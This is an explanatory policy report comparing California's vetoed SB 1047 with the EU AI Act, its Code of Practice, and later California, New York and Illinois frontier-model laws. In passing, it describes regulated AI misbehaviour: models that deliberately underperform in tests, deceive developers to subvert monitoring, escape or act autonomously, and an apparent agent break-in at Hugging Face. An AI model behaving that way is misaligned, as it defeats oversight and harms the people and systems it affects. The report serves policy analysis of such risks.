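The bill applied to "covered models". A model was covered if a developer trained it from scratch with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of more than $100 million. It was also covered if a developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on additional data, with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and at a cost of more than $10 million. CSIS gives the fine-tuning threshold as 10^25 FLOP, but the California Legislature's text sets it at 3 × 10^25. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano's critical comparison of the Californian and European laws, also gives the higher figure.

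For models trained from scratch, the bill's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, coincide when computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. If computing became cheaper, the cost threshold would determine which of these models the bill covered. At half the price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill.

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano wrote after the veto that no existing model met the bill's conditions. By May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the European and Californian thresholds. Training those fifteen would have triggered no obligations under SB 1047, though the EU presumes that such models pose systemic risk.

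Many of the duties extended to "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. This mattered most to developers who let anyone download their models, because they had to consider what strangers might do with the copies. Read literally, the definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although a much cheaper run may be enough to remove a model's safeguards. This gap matters less than it seems, because the developer's tests of the original model had to allow for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

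The bill's "critical harms" ranged from mass-casualty weapons to serious crimes by loosely supervised models, and the model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. A cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. The bill set no minimum number of deaths for "mass casualties".

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano object that building a nuclear bomb is already illegal, with or without a chatbot's help, and that the specifications are practically public. The second objection is weak because the bill exempted harm from information that was already easy to find. Criminal law does already cover the bomb-maker, but SB 1047 was aimed at the company whose model helped him, and a ban on building bombs does not require that company to test anything. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano also say that the bill "only addressed humanity-ending disasters", which is hard to reconcile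 with its threshold of $500 million in damage.

### Duties before training

Under SB 1047, a developer's first duties would have applied before it began training a model. It would have had to protect the model against intruders, including "advanced persistent threats" (skilled attackers with significant resources), which the AI Act does not name.

The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the model's training and switching off the model and every derivative under the developer's control. This requirement was narrower than its nickname, the "kill switch," suggests. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves, and it gave control of the shutdown to the developer rather than a government official. The developer would have had to set out in advance when it would use a shutdown and consider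 whether a sudden one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The main document SB 1047 would have required was a safety and security protocol, the bill's version of a safety framework. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. Senior staff had to make sure the company carried it out as written. The developer had to review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

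SB 1047 would also have required the protocol's protections to be good enough that a developer who carried them out successfully would meet its duty of reasonable care, so a company could not have complied by faithfully following a weak protocol.

### The bar on release

Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that investigators could trace the model's actions back to it.

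The bill's strictest provision would have barred a developer from making a model available for commercial or public use "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The bill did not define "unreasonable", but it listed considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar developers. That comparison would have counted against a company that was more careless than its competitors. It would have been less useful against an industry whose practices were uniformly poor, although none of the considerations was conclusive and a court could have held the whole industry to a higher standard.

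The ban also covered use inside the company. A developer could train and evaluate a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but could not then use it for the company's own work, such as writing software. The AI Act, by contrast, leaves open whether its rules cover internal use.

SB 1047 would have let a developer assess a model's risks itself and release the model without a licence or anyone's approval. Within 30 days after release, the developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, with the outcome of its risk assessment.

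### Auditors, incidents, employees and data centres

From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and then publish a redacted version of the audit report. The auditor would have had to assess the steps the developer had taken, but would not have been required to test the model independently. A state agency would have had until January 2027 to write binding rules for these audits, so the first auditors might have had only their profession's best practices to follow.

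Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about them. The bill listed four kinds:

- a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested;
- the theft, leak or escape of a model's parameters, or their malicious use;
- a critical failure of the controls on a model;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

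SB 1047 would have counted an incident only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not the harm happened. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an agent running on OpenAI models looks like an incident of the first kind. But the bill would have required a report only if the models met the compute and cost conditions and the break-in had made a critical harm more likely.

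The bill would also have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who took safety concerns to the state. They could have reported a breach of the developer's duties, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any model, including models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. Developers would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

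Finally, SB 1047 would have imposed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and stated business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's resources. It would not have had to report suspicious customers, but it would have had to keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. These duties appeared early in the bill's history. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes requirements for companies "providing the computing power".

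### What the August amendments removed

Amendments in mid-August weakened the bill. The Assembly's appropriations committee approved it by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August, subject to amendments, and the amended text followed four days later. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the fullest list of the changes. Calvin, who wrote it, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, and he presents several of them as clarifications.

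| Subject | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", with a list of relevant considerations |
| Civil penalties for developers | Possible without harm or imminent danger | Only for harm or an imminent threat, apart from separate penalties for whistleblower violations |
| False statements to the state | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
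| Court orders | Full shutdown and deletion named as remedies | Neither named; ordinary injunctions still available |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | Division removed; its three main tasks moved to an existing agency |
| Supervisory board | Five members | Nine members, with more technical expertise |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost threshold | No developer duties below $10 million of compute |
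| Testing | Specific tests set out before training | Specific tests recorded before release |
| Protocols and audit reports | Sent in full to the division | Published with redactions; full copies for the attorney general on request |
| Prices | Uniform price schedules for developers and cloud providers | Requirement removed |
| Contractors | Their own whistleblower programmes | Use of the developer's programme allowed |
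| Auditors | Non-binding guidance | Binding rules, and penalties for knowing misrepresentation |
| Responsibility for harm | Limits less explicit | Only harm that the developer's model caused or materially enabled |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably mattered most. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers could not foresee every harm. "Reasonable assurance" suggests that a developer must vouch for the result, whereas "reasonable care", a familiar test in American courts, concerns how the developer behaved. The new wording would have given a careful company a better defence if its model did something nobody could have predicted.

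According to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, the amendments focused liability on events that had already happened. That fairly describes the penalties, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous release in advance. Calvin calls the bar for such an order "high but reachable", because California courts grant one only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.

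The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. The changes seem to have done both, although they also made the rules for auditors stricter and gave the public access to documents that developers would otherwise have sent only to the state. The amended bill kept the ban on release and the shutdown capability but removed the Frontier Model Division, although Lee-Makiyama and Lozano still describe the division as part of the bill that Newsom vetoed.

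### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments made the bill milder. By then Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Californian Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, mainly because it imposed strict standards on large, expensive models even when they performed basic functions, instead of basing the standards on the risks of how people used the models. France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument against the EU's rules for models. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

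### Where SB 1047 went further than the AI Act

SB 1047 would have covered fewer models and a narrower range of harms than the AI Act, but it would have required more of the developers it covered. The table compares the enrolled bill with the Act's provisions for models with systemic risk.

| Matter | SB 1047 | EU AI Act | Which went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, plus the fine-tuning tier | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; smaller models by designation | AI Act |
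| Harms | Critical harms only | Also public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole | AI Act |
| Notice to the authorities | Redacted protocol before training; risk assessment up to 30 days after first use or release | Notification within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the threshold | AI Act, on early notice of a particular model |
| **Release** | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Duty to mitigate risk, with no express prohibition | **SB 1047** |
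| **Shutdown** | Capability required before training | No requirement | **SB 1047** |
| **Internal use** | Expressly covered, apart from training, evaluation and legal compliance | Disputed | **SB 1047** |
| **Outside checks** | Annual independent audit | No outside auditor or tester required | **SB 1047** |
| **Computing clusters** | Customer checks and shutdown capability | No duties for operators | **SB 1047** |
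| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay", for a wider range of harms | SB 1047 on speed, AI Act on breadth |
| Whistleblowers | Detailed rules in the bill | Protection through a separate EU directive | Neither clearly |
| Training data | No duty | Copyright policy and public summary of training content | AI Act |

Calvin called SB 1047 "light-touch", but experts who spoke to CSIS thought even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. According to CSIS, even the EU legislators who wanted the strictest rules "never entertained" mandatory shutdown authority or duties for companies that supply computing power.

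CSIS does not name the experts, but the negotiating record supports them on both points. The European Parliament took the most demanding position in the talks on models, so if it did not ask for a shutdown capability, the member states are unlikely to have offered one.

SB 1047's audit requirement was stricter than European law. Negotiators in Brussels discussed audits but left them out of the EU AI Act.

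CSIS's list of ideas that EU legislators never entertained does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and it is harder to tell how far the bill and the AI Act differ on this point. The AI Act's duty to mitigate risks may sometimes require a developer to withhold a model, but the Commission would have to infer this from general wording. California's attorney general could have relied on an express ban, though he would still have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable.

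## What does the EU's voluntary code of practice add to the law?

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail that Article 55 of the AI Act leaves open. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every GPAI developer. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with models in the upper tier.

### A voluntary route to a binding duty

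Signing the Code is voluntary, but the developer of a model with systemic risk must meet Article 55 either way. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance through "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code, so a company that rejects the Code may still have to explain point by point how its measures differ from the Code's.

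Developers that sign the Code have an easier time with the Commission, which concentrates on whether they keep to it. The Commission warns other developers that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and that the American administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission did make not signing less attractive, but "forcing" is too strong, since Meta declined and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

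The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law. Article 55 gives a formal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow European technical standards. A signatory that misses one of the Code's measures does not automatically break the law, but it would have to convince the Commission that it had met Article 55 in some other way.

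### How a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable

A signatory must finish its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the framework, the company sets out the levels of risk it recognises, the safeguards required at each level and when it expects its models to reach a higher level. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model.

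The company next identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every model in the upper tier:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

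The first three resemble the critical harms in SB 1047, which has no counterpart to manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must consider include major accidents, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. But the company judges which of these risks its model poses and whether they are systemic, so it has considerable discretion beyond the four compulsory risks.

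For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a word such as "moderate". The rules for testing are stricter. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms during tests. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

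The company then decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, a step that Article 55 does not mention. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must have defined measurable tiers based on what a model can do. One tier might begin where a model can guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company compares its findings with these tiers and adds a safety margin because tests may be flawed and users may break safeguards.

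If a model's systemic risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the company must keep the model off the market, restrict its release, or "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". The company then adds safeguards, such as filters or limits on who gets access, and repeats the assessment. The same rule covers further development and use, so the company may have to halt a training run as well as a launch.

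This is the closest European counterpart to SB 1047's ban on release. But a California court could have decided which risks were unreasonable, whereas a signatory to the code sets its own risk tiers and decides for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable. The code requires a tier that the model has not reached, but a company could meet that requirement and still set all its tiers too high. The main check is that the company must justify its criteria to the AI Office, which may conclude that they fall short of Article 55.

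The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. In the report, the company argues that the model's risks are acceptable and explains what would undermine that conclusion. The report also contains all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has provided an interim version and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Officials may therefore not see the full report until three weeks after the public has started using the model.

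The chapter also makes the Act's requirement of an "adequate level of cybersecurity" more specific. Each company must specify the attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must include a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack. SB 1047 was more demanding here because it named advanced persistent threats.

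### The dispute over outside testers

Many specialists thought that the AI Act should have required outside testing. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62 and 87 per cent of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would effectively reduce the risk, and 98 per cent considered such audits technically feasible. Whether enough qualified auditors exist is a separate question, and it became the harder one.

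The Code restores outside testing by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company, which may not control their conclusions. The company must give them adequate time, information and access. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version of the model with few safeguards, because a filter could otherwise hide a dangerous ability that a determined user would later uncover.

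A company can do without outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The new model must score no higher than the existing one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The existing model can be one released before the Code, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company can therefore compare its new model with one that no outsider has tested. This exception should rarely apply to a model that advances the frontier, because such a model usually scores higher than its predecessors.

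The Code also excuses a company that cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company may still release the model, but it must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, though it gives a reluctant company little reason to help increase their number. The company must justify the exception in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least see which companies use it repeatedly.

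After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer under the Code. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules, and they can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These evaluators test the model but, unlike SB 1047's auditors, do not certify that the company complies.

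### Four deadlines for incidents

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice (Samwald et al.) adds deadlines for the first report, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved. A reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to trigger the duty to report.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
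|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 1047 set a single reporting deadline of 72 hours, so the Code requires a faster first report only for infrastructure incidents. However, the Code also requires companies to report a single death or serious damage to one person's health, which SB 1047 would not normally have required.

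The Code's five-day reporting category expressly includes "cyberattacks", which fits the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face better than the wording of the Commission's guidelines does. OpenAI has signed the Code, under which the duty to report covers a model's entire life, including the period before release. If the models involved posed systemic risk, OpenAI should have reported to the AI Office within five days of learning of their role. The company's blog post about the break-in does not show that it missed the deadline, because OpenAI could have reported after publishing it and still been on time.

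### What changed between the drafts

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, was one of three working-group chairs responsible for the safety chapter. The experts consulted companies and other interested groups on successive drafts, so industry bargained over a text it did not write.

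Its clearest gain came in the third draft, of March 2025. Lexis+ reported that this draft gave developers more room in how they achieved the Code's safety aims and removed the key performance indicators, which would have given officials set measures to check. Under the draft, developers would also define for themselves when a risk becomes acceptable, and the final text kept this approach. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final chapter has 10. The drafters were also simplifying the structure, so the lower number does not mean that six duties were dropped.

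The final text gave companies some further flexibility through the exceptions for similar models and the option of a late report. They can also replace a listed security measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. But the code adds to Article 55, because its duty to use outside evaluators and its rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk go beyond the Act's express wording.

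Those two provisions were the main gains for the scientists who wanted stricter rules. They gained less on public disclosure, because a signatory has to publish only summaries of its framework and Model Reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* favors full publication with dangerous details removed, but describes the summaries as a significant improvement because several companies had published no safety framework at all. The chapter also offers whistleblowers little protection. It mentions non-retaliation against staff who report risks to the authorities only as an example of a healthy risk culture, and leaves the firm rules to the separate EU directive.

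The drafters had planned to finish the code by 2 May 2025 but took ten weeks longer, leaving developers 23 days between its publication and the start of their legal duties. In response, the Commission promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments just because they needed time to implement everything.

### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025 the Commission named the first signatories, some 26 companies according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups whose governments had wanted a code instead of binding duties.

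Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said he shared European businesses' concern that this overreach would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe.

Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit, because the Code adds a duty to use outside evaluators. His complaint that the Code creates legal uncertainty is weaker, because Article 55 is far vaguer than the Code. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55, but without an agreed description of what counts as compliance. By not signing, Meta did keep the freedom to argue that it can comply by doing less than the Code requires.

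Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Outlook Business reported that xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. Under the Commission's rules, xAI must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on those subjects. Its choice suggests that not every reluctant developer objected to the safety measures.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the Code's requirement for outside evaluation with the practice of eight leading developers. Signatures to the safety chapter cover four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI). The other four, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, were not on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026.

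### The Code in 2026

That list had 21 full signatories plus xAI, fewer than in August 2025. Accexible, which was listed in April, was no longer on it. All the major developers that signed at the start remained, so the departures made little difference to the code's coverage of frontier models.

The Commission was still offering the July 2025 text of the Code and focused on how companies apply it. The signatories set up a taskforce for this purpose, chaired by the AI Office. In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) added a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company. The Code itself offers a model arrangement in which the executive who monitors systemic risk may not also run research or product development.

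On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI described how its practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This was the company's own account of its practices. In August, the AI Office's first formal requests for information included questions about independent external evaluations (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

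In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Outside evaluators partly address this objection, but they see only what the company gives them, and the Code's exceptions may allow the company to do without them.

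The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. If the Office updates the text, each signatory will have to decide again whether to sign.

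## What have US states enacted since the veto?

By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models. In September 2026 California added two laws about the outside experts who check AI systems. The three frontier model laws share a template, which draws heavily on the work of the experts Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047.

### The case for transparency

Newsom asked three people to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's findings in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. Most of its proposals would make developers disclose more, and none of its eight principles calls for a ban on release like the one in SB 1047.

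Bommasani and colleagues begin by arguing that a developer tests its own model and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, while everyone else depends on what it chooses to publish. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 34 per cent for openness about training data, 31 per cent for reducing risks and 15 per cent for the effects of models in use. Bommasani and colleagues compare this lack of openness with the tobacco and oil industries, where companies knew more about the harm their products did than they told the public, but say they do not attribute the same motives to AI developers.

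Disclosure also has practical advantages for lawmakers. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so publishing it costs them little. Officials can use it to decide whether they need stricter rules and where to direct enforcement. American courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish uncontroversial facts than one to publish subjective judgements, because the constitutional right to free speech limits what a state can make a company say.

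Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency does not guarantee accountability or redress. They summarise their approach as "trust but verify", and rely on outside evaluators, whistleblowers and an incident-reporting system for the verification. They also favour legal protection for independent researchers, because developers' terms of service often forbid safety testing.

Newsom had asked for a law grounded in evidence. The group's definition of evidence included simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, because nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. This argument supports acting before a catastrophe, and disclosure rules help produce the missing evidence. But the argument is less useful for deciding what a state should do once the evidence shows that a particular model is dangerous.

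### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides companies into two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The more demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

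SB 53 dropped SB 1047's condition on training cost, so cheaper computing will not take models out of its scope. But its revenue test limits which developers have more than basic duties. A start-up that spent $1 billion of its investors' money on training but had few customers would have been fully subject to SB 1047, whereas SB 53 gives it only basic duties. Trade associations complained that the test would miss small companies with dangerous models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Bommasani and colleagues had given the same warning. The complaint is fair, though changing the revenue figure would not bring in a company that reaches the frontier using less than 10^26 operations.

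The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. SB 1047's damage threshold was $500 million.

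A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include the capabilities it treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

SB 53 largely lets the company decide what its framework contains. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The company must comply with its own framework or face a civil penalty. Unlike under SB 1047, a company can apparently comply by following a weak plan, and it can also weaken a commitment without anyone's approval.

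A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report contains only basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Companies may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

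SB 53 also covers models that stay inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement is much weaker than SB 1047's ban, which extended to internal use, but it is clearer than the EU AI Act's treatment of such use.

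#### Incidents and whistleblowers

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These deadlines matter less than the narrow definition of an incident. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

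Under SB 53, a developer would therefore have no duty to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters if nobody was hurt, although a signatory to the EU's Code of Practice would have to report it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably be reportable under SB 53 only in the deception category, which requires that the models deceived OpenAI itself, not just that they attacked another company.

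SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

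An engineer in another department has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 makes that law more useful because it is now illegal for a large developer to violate its own safety framework. The special protections do not cover contractors, including outside testers, who may be the first to see that a model is dangerous.

#### What SB 53 lost on the way

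Earlier versions of the bill protected contractors. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also describes annual third-party audits, which would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed both provisions to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, narrowed the definitions of several kinds of incident to cases of actual harm, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

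The loss of the audits was the most serious, because independent checks were half of what Bommasani and colleagues had proposed. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but not to use any. It also does not protect independent researchers. The law mostly requires developers to publish what careful companies were already publishing. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. The legal duty is still useful, because a company under competitive pressure can drop a voluntary practice more easily than a legally required one.

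### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and at that point it was closer to SB 1047. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) records that the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It required large developers to have a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours, and it barred them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The wording of that ban was nearly the same as in the bill Newsom had vetoed.

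Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after she and the legislature had agreed to change it. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains that she made her approval conditional on amendments bringing the bill closer to the Californian law. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

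Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, date the final version of the Act to 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) replaced the article created by the 2025 bill with a new one. The new article follows SB 53, which has no ban on release, so it drops the 2025 bill's ban. According to MultiState, the final Act also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

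The amendment adopted California's definition of a frontier model and dropped the $100 million condition. Dropping the condition widened the law, but its fuller duties, like California's, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the 72 hours may start later. According to Hochul's memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company could gain time by investigating slowly. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the final deadline also runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which would mostly prevent such delays.

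New York also went further than California in setting up a regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, as Pozza and colleagues report, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53. If the New York office uses this power, the two laws may diverge again.

### Illinois and the return of the audit

When Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report, legislators in both New York and Illinois were considering annual third-party audits. Only Illinois enacted them, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. In WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

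Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the Californian and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It adds stronger internal channels for whistleblowers. *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI*, from the news service Particle, also describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

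The main addition in the Illinois law is that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law applies from 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators amended the bill to clarify who is qualified to audit and what an audit should include, partly in response to Anthropic's concerns (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

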